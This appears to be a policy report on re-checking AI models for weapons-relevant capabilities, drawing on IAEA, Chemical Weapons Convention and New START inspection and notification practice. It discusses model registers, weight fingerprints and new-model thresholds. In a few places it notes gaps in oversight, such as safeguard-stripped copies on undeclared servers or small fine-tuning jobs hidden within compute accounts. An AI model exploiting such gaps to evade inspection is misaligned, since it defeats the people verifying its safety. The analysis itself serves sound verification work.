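# Routine, special and challenge inspections in arms control as templates for re-checking AI models

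## Why a finding about an AI model must be renewed, and three treaty systems that renew findings

Arms-control inspections check, on site or from a distance, whether a state is keeping a promise to limit its weapons. States have built several inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons since the 1950s. In all of them, an inspection shows only how things stood on the day, and they can change the day after. Proposed inspections of artificial intelligence (AI) models, which would usually check whether a model would give serious help to someone making a weapon or planning a cyberattack, have the same problem, and developers alter their models far more often than states alter reactors or missiles. No treaty known to be in force gives inspectors a right to examine AI models, so the AI versions of the treaty rules are still proposals.

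Suppose an inspectorate, the body that carries out the checks, tests a model in March. Its staff ask the model several hundred questions about pathogens, explosives and breaking into computer networks through an ordinary chat window, and specialists grade the answers. The inspectorate's finding is that the model, as examined, gives no prohibited help. The developer keeps the product's name but trains the model further in April to write better software, and in May connects it to a web browser and a machine on which it can run programs.

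Some of the March work is still valid. The questions and pass marks are as good as they were, and so is the record of which model the inspectors tested, provided they took a digital fingerprint of its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds). The finding also still applies to any customers who still use the March version in a plain chat window.

But nobody has put the questions to the April version. It is the model that the inspectors tested, with extra training, and it probably kept most of its factual knowledge, so it is reasonable to guess that it would answer in much the same way. The May change then invalidates a part of the finding that might have survived the April change. The inspectors tested a model that could only write text for a person, who would have had to do the work. They have no evidence about a model that can look up a missing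 step, run a program, read the error message and try again, and they would have none even if the developer had not changed the weights since March.

Changes to a model mostly undermine reassuring findings. If the inspectors had found in March that the model did give dangerous help, adding a browser in May would hardly have cast doubt on that finding. But a new tool or another round of training can easily overturn a finding that a model cannot or will not do something, which is the kind a developer needs to keep its product on sale. Such findings therefore need re-verification, which means checking again whether they still hold.

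### How a model changes after a finding

The largest change is a new base model, for which the developer repeats the main training run with new data or more computing power. The old test questions can be reused, but the old results no longer apply. A post-training update is a smaller, routine change in which the developer adjusts the existing weights, perhaps to correct a fault or add a skill. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the US-China talks on AI, lists rapid software iteration among the reasons frontier AI is harder to govern than early nuclear technology was.

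Other changes leave the weights as they were. The browser in the example is part of the model's scaffold, which is the software, tools and instructions around a model that let it act. Safeguards are also partly outside the weights. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, has worked with the developer Anthropic on classifiers, programs that flag dangerous nuclear content in a model's conversations. If a developer makes such a filter more lenient, users can get answers they could not get before, even though the model is the same.

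People outside the company can also change a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a copy, which means training it further on their own examples. If a developer has published the weights, anyone can download them and do this without telling anybody. The fine-tuned copy may no longer refuse requests that inspectors saw the original refuse, and if it runs on a private machine, inspectors may never learn that it exists.

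A finding can become outdated even when the model has not changed. Users keep looking for "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that get past a model's refusals, and a new one changes what the model will reveal. According to Asia Society, the US government used its export rules in mid-2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because hostile states and groups might jailbreak it.

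A developer knows what it changed in a model but may not know the effect, which is a reason not to leave re-checking to the developer. Training adjusts a vast number of weights together, and nobody can reliably tell from the new values which abilities have changed. Abilities also tend to change together. A model that has become better at finding faults in its own code has probably become better at finding them in other people's code, and many intrusions begin with finding such faults.

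After an update, the developer will test for the improvement it wanted but may not test for other changes, since tests for help with weapons are slow, need specialists and in some fields are secret. According to Asia Society, the NNSA and the US national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for cyber abilities. No developer can rerun tests like these on its own after every update.

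### Three systems

The oldest of the three systems belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which began work in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each member state without nuclear weapons must conclude an agreement with the agency covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The agreement forbids the state to divert the material to nuclear explosives but does not limit how much it may hold. The agency's own inspectors must establish that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* put their number at about 270 and the yearly cost of verification at about 148 million euros in 2020. The agency decides when to inspect. Besides routine inspections, which check declared items under a standing plan and imply no suspicion, it can seek a special inspection when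 it judges its information inadequate. Other states can give it information but cannot order an inspection. The system remains in operation, and more than 180 countries have agreements with the agency.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Members that had stocks had to declare and destroy them, and the last with a declared stockpile, the United States, finished in 2023. The inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Much of its continuing work is routine inspection of ordinary chemical plants whose products or equipment could serve a weapons programme. Unlike the IAEA system, the convention also lets any member state request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another member state, declared or not. More than 190 states belong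 to the convention, but none requested a challenge inspection in its first twenty-five years.

New START, which took effect in 2011, bound only the United States and Russia. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty had no separate inspectorate, so each side sent its own inspectors to the other's bases. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *New START Treaty*, gives the yearly quota as 18 inspections per side. Ten were for sites with deployed weapons, where inspectors could count the warheads mounted on one missile, and eight were for sites that held only non-deployed systems. Within its quota, the inspecting side chose which sites to visit and needed no reason. It had no right to demand entry to sites the other side had never declared. Concerns about such sites went to a joint commission, which was supposed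 to meet at least twice a year.

New START inspections had stopped years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and it has no successor. The United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement laid out no steps toward limits on arsenals. New START is therefore useful as an example of a worked design, with a record of what it could and could not withstand.

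### Checks inside a state and checks between states

These systems do not all have the same purpose. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), written by nuclear specialists for people who work on AI verification, separates two jobs that AI writers tend to conflate. The IAEA checks activity inside a state. It has to determine that a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, and to detect in good time if enough material for a weapon goes missing. In arms-control verification, two or more governments agree on a restriction, and each then judges whether what it observes of the others is consistent with it. This second job has no standard form. It was extremely intrusive under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, whereas the monitoring network of the nuclear test-ban treaty works entirely from a distance.

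The Chemical Weapons Convention falls outside the scheme, which covers nuclear weapons, but it has features of both categories. Its routine inspections of chemical plants resemble the IAEA's work. A challenge inspection starts when one government accuses another, though OPCW inspectors carry it out.

An AI agreement could follow either pattern. States might promise that companies on their territory will not offer models that help with weapons, and let an international body test those models. That would resemble the IAEA, which Panda and McKeon observe is usually invoked by AI writers for domestic checks of this kind, on the computing used to train or run models. Rival governments might instead restrain their own most advanced development, which would be much closer to New START. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) gives the example of a cap on the computing power that anyone may use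 to train a new model, with every signatory able to confirm that no one has exceeded it.

The choice determines whom a re-check has to satisfy. In an IAEA-like system, one inspectorate reports to all the members, and the host government may side with it against a careless company. In a system between rivals, each government has to satisfy itself and allow for the possibility that the other government and its companies are hiding the same thing. Evidence that is good enough in the first system, such as test results certified by the company's own national regulator, might count for little in the second.

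The IAEA pattern also fits AI awkwardly because its comprehensive inspections apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspection only of the material and sites they choose to offer, as the U.S. Department of Energy explains. An AI inspectorate that copied this arrangement would have its weakest rights in the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Current American practice is already somewhat similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main source of expertise in testing models, examines systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under arrangements that Asia Society describes as wholly voluntary.

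### Checks by the calendar and checks after an event

All three systems use both periodic checks, which happen because time has passed, and event-driven checks. An event-driven check can follow a listed change that the treaty requires a state to report by a deadline (a notification), a doubt within the inspectorate, or an accusation by another state.

| System | Periodic | Event-driven |
|---|---|---|
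| IAEA safeguards | Routine inspections, more frequent where the material is closer to usable in a bomb | Reports of imports, exports and other changes in stock; special inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yearly declarations; routine inspections of declared plants | Declarations of activity added after the yearly plan; challenge inspections |
| New START | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side; data exchange twice a year | Notice within 48 hours when a missile or other limited item left its factory; exhibition of a new type of missile |

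Some of the event-driven entries are only messages. When a missile leaves a factory, for example, no inspector has to travel, but the other side learns from the message what it should expect to find on its next visit.

Scheduled visits and a duty to report changes would each leave a gap if used alone. If inspectors visited the model from March only every six months, they would return in September, after the public had been using the updated model for five months. A duty to report changes would have brought them back in April and again in May. But that duty works only if the developer reports, and the developer has a commercial reason to regard its update as too minor to mention. The duty also wouldn't cover a jailbreak discovered in July, because the developer would have changed nothing. Inspectors would catch it, but not until the scheduled visit in September.

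### Talks on AI in late 2026

By the end of 2026, governments had discussed AI often but had agreed on very little that an inspector could check. China and the United States opened a new AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). An earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the US administration changed. Later in September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but sharing methods would not in itself let either side test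 the other's models.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent also said the two presidents had an understanding that humans must take part in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so testing a model for weapons knowledge would not show whether either side was honouring it.

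The United Nations' proposals are more ambitious but less detailed. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would have to include common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses verification by oversight, by proofs and by infrastructure, and cautions that these mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

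Asia Society doubts that the US-China talks will produce a single arms-control treaty. It expects one to two years of work toward a looser arrangement of technical channels between expert bodies, political supervision above them, and narrow confidence-building measures that begin with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. Its reasons are mostly bureaucratic, since CAISI can test a model but cannot hold back its release, the American agencies with more power lack CAISI's expertise, and Beijing has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

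## Declaring what exists and keeping the record current

An inspectorate can only re-check the models it knows about, so it needs a list of them and notice when one changes. New START had the most detailed arrangement of this kind. Each government held a database of the other's long-range missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, and for twelve years the two exchanged about six messages a day, many of them corrections to these databases.

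### How New START's record worked

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written to inform the Senate, explains what each side had to declare and when. Within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, each side had to send the other complete data on the number, locations and technical characteristics of its weapons of each type. These declarations became the treaty's database. Each side sent the full data again every six months, no later than 30 days after the six-month period ended, which in practice meant late March and late September.

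Between those dates, each side had five days to report most changes. If a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, for example, both the missile and the silo became "non-deployed", and the change had to be reported. But each side reported warhead numbers only in the half-yearly update and to inspectors who had already arrived at a base, a gap that became important once inspections stopped.

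The notices followed fixed forms, which the US Department of Defense publishes. Each carried a country code, the year, a running number and a reference to any earlier notice on the same matter. The sender filled in the type of weapon, the place with its coordinates, the date, the change in the number of items and the new total. The receiver could therefore spot a lost notice by a gap in the running numbers, and a mistake by a total that differed from its own records. If a notice was unclear, the receiver could ask for an explanation.

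Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the identifiers on non-deployed missiles were meant to reduce worries about hidden stocks. Suppose the database lists six missiles at a depot and an inspector finds six. Without serial numbers, they could be six others, or the same six that another inspector saw elsewhere a month earlier. The inspector can check each serial number against the database, and any missile whose number isn't listed is evidence of a false declaration.

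Each side had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory. According to the *Analysis*, this was meant to let the other side watch the departure by satellite. Russia puts many of its solid-fuelled missiles on trucks, which are hard to find once they have dispersed, so a notice five days after the departure would have come too late for the Americans to watch it. Each side also had to give 14 days' notice of one major bomber exercise a year, and advance notice of missile launches, since either could look like preparation for an attack.

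Countries could report most other changes afterwards because the changes left something to check. A missile moved into storage, for example, would usually still be there a week later. Advance notice of maintenance would also have let a rival know which silos were about to be empty.

### Nuclear material and chemical plants

The IAEA's accounting reports are slower. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state first declares all its nuclear material and then reports each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, so the agency might not learn of a 1 May shipment until 30 June. For larger exports, however, the state must normally give notice at least two weeks before it packs the material, so that inspectors can measure and seal it first.

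Unlike a list of missiles, an account of nuclear material can be tested by arithmetic. Plant operators periodically stop and measure everything they hold, usually about once a year, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of material, receives 120, ships 100 and then measures 518, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Measurement error may explain the whole difference, but the inspectors know which discrepancy to investigate.

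The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to declare, within 90 days of the end of each year, what their listed plants did that year. They must also declare most planned production of the listed chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins. If a plant adds to its plans later, the state must declare the addition at least five days before the work starts. Plants that produce less than a threshold amount are exempt. For phosgene, a former war gas now used to make plastics, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year at one plant. States can report production of chemicals in the same category as phosgene in broad ranges, which protects commercial secrets.

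How early a state should declare a new plant has long been disputed in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA needs the plant's design to plan where to put cameras and take measurements. The original rule, Code 3.1 of the arrangements attached to a safeguards agreement, let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, when the building might be nearly complete. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency changed the rule. Under modified Code 3.1, a state must provide design information as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction.

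Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one. The agency replied that neither party could change the arrangement alone. In September 2009, Iran told the agency about an unfinished uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. This notice was early under the old rule, because no nuclear material had arrived, but years late under the modified rule. Iran applied the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021.

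An AI agreement would also have to settle when the duty to declare begins. If a developer had to declare a model only on release, its staff could use the model internally for months before inspectors knew of it. A duty based on modified Code 3.1 would begin when the developer decides to start a large training run. The first entry would have many blanks, because a model has no weights to identify before training and its abilities are hard to predict. But inspectors would know that a model was coming and could prepare tests. The Iranian case is also a reason for the agreement itself to bar any party from going back to an older reporting rule on its own.

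### How the exchange ended

New START's exchange of updates and notices worked well for most of the treaty's term. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that the two sides had sent over 2,300 notices by May 2012, and it describes the updates and notices together as a "living document". By 1 February 2023 the two sides had sent 25,449 notices.

Inspections stopped before the notices did. The two governments agreed to pause inspections in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, but they sent nearly 860 notices between September 2020 and the following spring. In *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*, the Federation of American Scientists judged that notices and satellites had provided adequate verification during the pause. That may have been true for a year, but it depended on both sides continuing to send notices and on the last inspections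 being recent.

In 2022 Russia refused to let inspectors return. On 28 February 2023 it formally suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending notices. President Vladimir Putin said Russia would not resume unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms-control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia rejected a US proposal for an emergency meeting of the treaty's joint commission. The United States then withheld its own half-yearly data in March and its notices from 1 June, but offered to resume if Russia did.

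Russia said it would continue to announce missile launches because a separate 1988 agreement also required it. Designers of an AI scheme could create this kind of overlap deliberately. If an incident hotline or a safety agreement between governments also required the most important notices, those notices might continue even if the main treaty collapsed.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States never formally replied, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Six days later, a US official denied that the two countries had any informal deal, RFE/RL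 reported. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the United States, Russia and China announced in November has no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### What each side could still know

A fact sheet by the arms-control research group Deep Cuts, written while the treaty was still in force, concluded that each side could probably still use satellites to check the other's missiles, launchers and bombers against the limits. Warheads were harder to check because one missile can carry several under its nose cone, where satellites can't count them.

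Russia's last declared total, from September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States judged Russia had probably stayed under the limit through the end of that year. American officials were less sure about 2024. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits that year, but found that it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of it. The department added that inspections and data would have reduced this uncertainty but not eliminated it.

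Russia had much the same difficulty with American forces, although the United States did report having 1,419 warheads and 662 deployed missiles and bombers in March 2023. When the treaty expired, so did both sides' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, which the Council on Foreign Relations counts among the ways the treaty had built confidence. The American public also lost the State Department's yearly compliance reports, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes ended with the treaty.

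The old record kept some value for years after the messages stopped, mainly because missile forces change slowly and silos are large enough to see by satellite. An AI register would go out of date faster. Satellite images can show a data centre but not which model is running inside it, and a developer can replace that model in an afternoon. After six months without notices, inspectors could have little more than a list of buildings and withdrawn products.

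### A sample register entry

An AI register needs to identify each model as a serial number identifies a missile. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is better than a product name, which is unreliable because a developer can keep it while changing the model, as in the March example. A program computes the hash, a short string of characters, from the entire file of weights. The same file always gives the same string, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used method, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3.

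Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, so a developer can register it without revealing its most valuable secret. It also should not be possible to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Researchers have produced files with matching fingerprints using older methods, such as MD5 and SHA-1, so each entry should name its method, and inspectors should be able to demand a new fingerprint if that method is broken.

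A fingerprint is computed from a model's weights, so it cannot be moved to another model the way a painted serial number can be moved to another missile. But any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, however little it affects the model's behavior. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run. The rounded copy behaves almost the same but has a different fingerprint, so it needs its own entry in the register. Inspectors also cannot tell from two fingerprints whether the developer corrected a minor fault or retrained the model for a month. If the developer sends a fingerprint by email, the file it identifies may not be the one customers are using, and inspectors need access to the machines to check.

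The entry sketched below is for the model from the March example, after its developer retrained it in April and gave it a browser in May. The details are invented, but the deadlines come from New START.

| Field | Sample entry | When to report a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | A-17, version 2; replaces version 1 | Advance notice: 48 hours before anyone outside the developer can use it |
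| Fingerprint of the weights | SHA-256: 9e41…07bc | Advance notice, in the same message |
| Training compute | Between 1 and 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Half-yearly update |
| Tools | Web browser; machine for running programs | Advance notice of an added tool; five-day notice of a removed one |
| Safeguards | Filters for nuclear, biological and cyber requests, release 6 | Advance notice before loosening a filter; five-day notice of other changes |
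| Places of deployment | Two data centres in State A; one copy run by a customer | Five-day notice; advance notice before another copy of the weights leaves the developer's control |
| Date of last check | 14 March: version 1, chat window only. Version 2: none | Five-day notice, from the inspectorate |

The last line is the most useful for re-verification because it shows that the March finding covers neither the current weights nor the browser.

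Advance notice makes most sense for changes that nobody can undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can copy them within minutes, so a notice five days later comes too late to act on. A developer can withdraw new tools or weaker filters, but people may already have misused them. Moving a model from one declared data centre to another is more like putting a missile into storage, and notice within five days should be soon enough. Developers can report training compute, the amount of calculation that went into the model, in the half-yearly update because a new fingerprint already shows that the weights have changed. The broad range in the sample follows the chemical convention.

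The 48 hours' notice would be less useful for AI models than it was under New START, where the other side had satellites ready to use, because nobody can watch a file of weights leave a building. In two days, inspectors with access to the developer's machines could compute the fingerprint themselves and compare the new version with the old entry, but specialists could not repeat several hundred test questions. If the agreement requires a new test before release, the notice has to be longer.

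The volume of notices looks manageable. Under New START, six notices a day covered the long-range nuclear forces of two countries, and a staffed centre in each capital handled them. A large developer might change its models' instructions more than six times a day and test several versions on different customers at once, but its software could send the notices automatically.

The half-yearly update would still be useful. Someone will forget to send a notice, or send it with the wrong version number, and a complete list is the simplest way to find such errors. The list should include withdrawn models. Under New START, closed bases stayed in the database, and inspectors could still visit them. The case for doing this is stronger with AI, because a developer can put an old model back into service far faster than an army can rebuild a missile base.

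### What the record leaves out

All these records are limited to what someone declared, and some omissions are legal. Russia has a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an autonomous underwater weapon that never came under New START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), and the treaty did not track warheads after crews had removed them from their missiles. An AI register could have similar gaps if it covered only models on public sale, or only those above a certain amount of training compute. The first rule would exclude a company's internal models, and the second might exclude a small model trained on a large one's outputs.

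Other omissions are deliberate. Before September 2009, an inspector could have checked every item Iran had declared and found nothing about Fordow. For AI, the equivalent might be a second copy of a registered model, with its safeguards removed, on an undeclared server. The register would not help inspectors find the server, but if they came across the copy, its fingerprint would probably match nothing in the register, and they would know something was wrong.

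False entries are easier to deal with, as long as inspectors visit. The State Department argues in its report that inspections can deter a side from making false warhead declarations because it risks being caught. At each base, Russia had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before the Americans chose one to open. A developer that registers one model's fingerprint but runs another model takes a comparable risk if inspectors can choose a machine and check what is on it.

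AI inspectors might also account for computing time the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A data centre with 50,000 AI chips has about 218 million chip-hours available in half a year. If it declares 150 million for training and serving customers, inspectors can ask about the other 68 million. Idle or broken chips will explain some of the difference. The method could expose a large undeclared training run at a declared site, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing. A job that used 1,000 chips for two days would take 48,000 chip-hours, about 0.02% of the total, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary errors in the accounts.

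## Deciding which changes make a new model

A register can record every change to a model, but inspectors cannot repeat several hundred specialist tests after each one. They need a rule for deciding when a change means that an earlier finding no longer applies. New START's negotiators needed a similar rule because the treaty let both countries modernise their missiles within its limits. They defined a "new type" of missile in terms that an inspector could check with a measuring tape.

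### The test for a new missile

Under New START, a missile belonged to a new type if it differed from every previously declared type in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages, the sections that have their own engines
- the type of propellant in any stage
- the length, by more than 3%, of either the first stage or the whole missile without its front section (the part that carries the warheads)
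- the diameter of the first stage, by more than 3%

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the negotiators chose the figure of 3% to match the tolerance for measurements at inspections. If an inspector's measurement came within 3% of the declared size, the declaration stood. With a threshold of 1%, ordinary measuring errors would have made existing missiles count as new.

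Suppose a country has declared a three-stage missile that burns solid fuel, and its engineers draw up two possible successors.

| Measure | Declared type | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Propellant | Solid throughout | Solid throughout | Solid throughout |
| Length without front section | 20.00 m | 20.50 m (+2.5%) | 20.50 m (+2.5%) |
| Length of first stage | 8.00 m | 8.20 m (+2.5%) | 8.20 m (+2.5%) |
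| Diameter of first stage | 2.00 m | 2.05 m (+2.5%) | 2.07 m (+3.5%) |

Design A belongs to the old type. Design B is two centimetres wider, which takes it over the threshold. To count as new, Design B must also differ from every other declared type. If the list includes a second missile that is 2.08 metres wide and 23 metres long, Design B nearly matches its width but is about 11% shorter, so it still counts as new. The list could include missiles no longer in service. The American Peacekeeper, for example, remained an existing type because some of its silos were still standing.

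The country could list Design A separately as a "variant", a label for missiles of one type that inspectors could tell apart. Variants allowed a country to declare a modest improvement without claiming to have built a new missile. Such an improvement might still matter, because Design A's first stage is 2.5% larger in every direction, which gives it nearly 8% more volume for fuel.

New START's definition of a new type also left out much of what makes a missile dangerous. A missile with better guidance would not count as a new type, and neither would one that carried six warheads instead of one, since the length measurement excluded the front section. The treaty could leave warheads out of the definition because inspectors counted them separately.

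### From prototype to new type

A missile still under development was classed as a prototype, not yet a new type. The side developing it first notified the other when a prototype reached a declared facility. The notification form, in the *Annex on Notifications to the Protocol*, asks for the usual details plus the length and diameter of the missile and its first stage, to the nearest centimetre.

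Prototypes did not count towards the limits on deployed weapons, so a country could alter or cancel a new missile programme before it had to give up other missiles to make room. In exchange, it had to keep prototypes away from submarine bases and from the maintenance facilities of land-based missile bases. If it cancelled the programme, it had to say so, and the remaining prototypes stayed under the treaty until it destroyed them.

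A missile stopped being a prototype after its twentieth flight test or 30 days before its first deployment. The country then had to declare it a new type and supply technical data, including its weight, dimensions and number of stages. It could also do this earlier. From that point, the new missile's launchers counted towards a limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The missiles themselves counted once they were deployed.

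The country also had to exhibit the new missile. It chose the place and date and announced the exhibition 30 days ahead. The other side's inspectors arrived a day or two beforehand, measured the missile, and received three photographs of each item on display. Later inspectors could compare the missiles they found at bases with the signed report from the exhibition. Exhibitions had no yearly quota, so attending one did not count against a country's 18 inspections.

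An AI agreement could copy most of this sequence. A developer would report a prototype when its staff could first use a new model, and declare the model 30 days before release, which would give inspectors far more time than the 48 hours in the sample register entry. Both notices depend on who is about to get access, so they would also alert inspectors to a risk that grows with the number of users while the weights stay the same. The count of twenty flights has no good equivalent. Governments announce missile launches and can watch each other's launches from a distance, but no outsider can see how often a company's engineers use a model. A time limit would be easier to check. For example, a prototype could automatically become a declared model 60 days after staff first gained access.

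### New kinds of weapon

The definition of a new type worked only for weapons already recognisable as long-range ballistic missiles. For less familiar weapons, New START had the category of "new kinds" of strategic offensive arms. If one side believed the other was developing a new kind, it could raise this in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled disputes. The form for doing so has little more than a space for the question and a space for the reply.

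The commission could not stop a country from deploying a disputed weapon. The country had to try to resolve the question there, but the treaty did not require it to delay deployment in the meantime. The United States also said during the negotiations that it would not regard future non-nuclear systems as new kinds if they fell outside the treaty's other definitions.

Four weapons that President Putin presented in 2018 show where the treaty's coverage ended. Sarmat, a very large silo-launched missile, plainly fitted the definition of a land-based ballistic missile, and Russia accepted that it would count. Avangard, a glider that separates from its missile and manoeuvres through the atmosphere, was harder to classify because the treaty defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight. But Russia mounted Avangard on an existing type of missile, treated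 the combination as covered, and showed it to American inspectors in November 2019.

Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, fitted none of the treaty's definitions. A cruise missile flies on aerodynamic lift, like an aeroplane, and the treaty dealt with such missiles only as armament for bombers. Russia therefore maintained that the treaty covered neither weapon.

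The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021) reports that two American officials complained to the Senate in May 2019 that Russia was developing weapons that would not count under the treaty. General John Hyten, who commanded US strategic forces, had suggested expanding the treaty to include them. Some analysts wanted to refuse an extension unless Russia agreed. Others preferred to extend first and negotiate afterwards, since most of the new weapons would not enter service until late in the 2020s. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 without changing its scope. The commission last met that October. Putin announced successful tests of Poseidon and Burevestnik in October 2025, and the treaty expired less than four months later with the status of these weapons still unresolved.

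AI developers could produce new kinds of system much faster. Suppose an agreement requires registration of individual models above a certain size, and a company then sells a service in which fifty models below that size divide up a task and check each other's work. If the agreement has only a discussion forum for such cases, the service may have millions of users before the forum agrees on an agenda.

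Making the developer wait for a ruling would solve that problem but create another, because a rival government could object to every release and hold up a competitor's products for months. A fixed deadline would limit the delay. Under New START, a country had 15 days to answer a request for a meeting of the commission. An AI commission could also have 15 days to rule. If it failed to agree, the developer could release the system but would have to submit it to a full re-check.

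### What current AI rules count as a new model

The European Union has the most explicit numerical test, but its purpose is to determine when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the company may take on a provider's legal duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes a change is significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

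The threshold would be 10²⁶ operations for the model in the sample register entry, whose developer used up to 3 × 10²⁶. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that few current modifications are expected to reach the threshold.

A company that modifies a model often does not know how much compute went into the original. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Oddly, for a very large model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company that knows the figure can use thirty times as much compute before the presumption applies as one that cannot estimate it.

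The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original developer does to a model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never makes a new model. This is sensible for deciding who is responsible, since the developer remains responsible throughout. But an inspectorate that borrowed the rule would not have to return after either the April or the May update in the running example.

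The EU addresses that problem in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers who sign the code promise to update their safety reports when they have reason to think the conclusions no longer hold, for example after further training or after the model gains access to new tools. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. This is closer to what inspectors need, but the developer still decides whether the old conclusions hold.

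California's 2025 frontier AI law requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially", but it does define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by postponing part of the training.

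The companies' early policies called for new tests when "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) had grown by a fixed multiple. OpenAI planned in 2023 to repeat its tests after every doubling, Anthropic after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind (in 2024) after every sixfold increase. Companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 called for another risk assessment when a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This standard better describes what matters, but two honest people could disagree about whether a particular update meets it.

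A new use can also move a system designed for a low-risk purpose into a stricter legal category, as the Brussels think tank CERRE points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE considers general-purpose and agentic systems especially difficult because their intended purpose is hard to define.

### Why compute is a worse measure than length

Training compute seems like a natural counterpart to a missile's length, since it is a number and larger models tend to be more capable, but it is harder to verify. Any inspector with a tape can measure a missile and get the same answer. Training compute can't be read off a model's weights, so inspectors have to estimate it from the number of chips, how long they ran and how heavily the developer used them. Much of that information comes from the developer.

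Measuring compute also misses important changes, because a developer can greatly improve a model with very little additional training. Missile designers, by contrast, cannot usually add thousands of kilometres of range without altering the engines, the fuel or the size of the missile, so the treaty's measurements would catch most large improvements.

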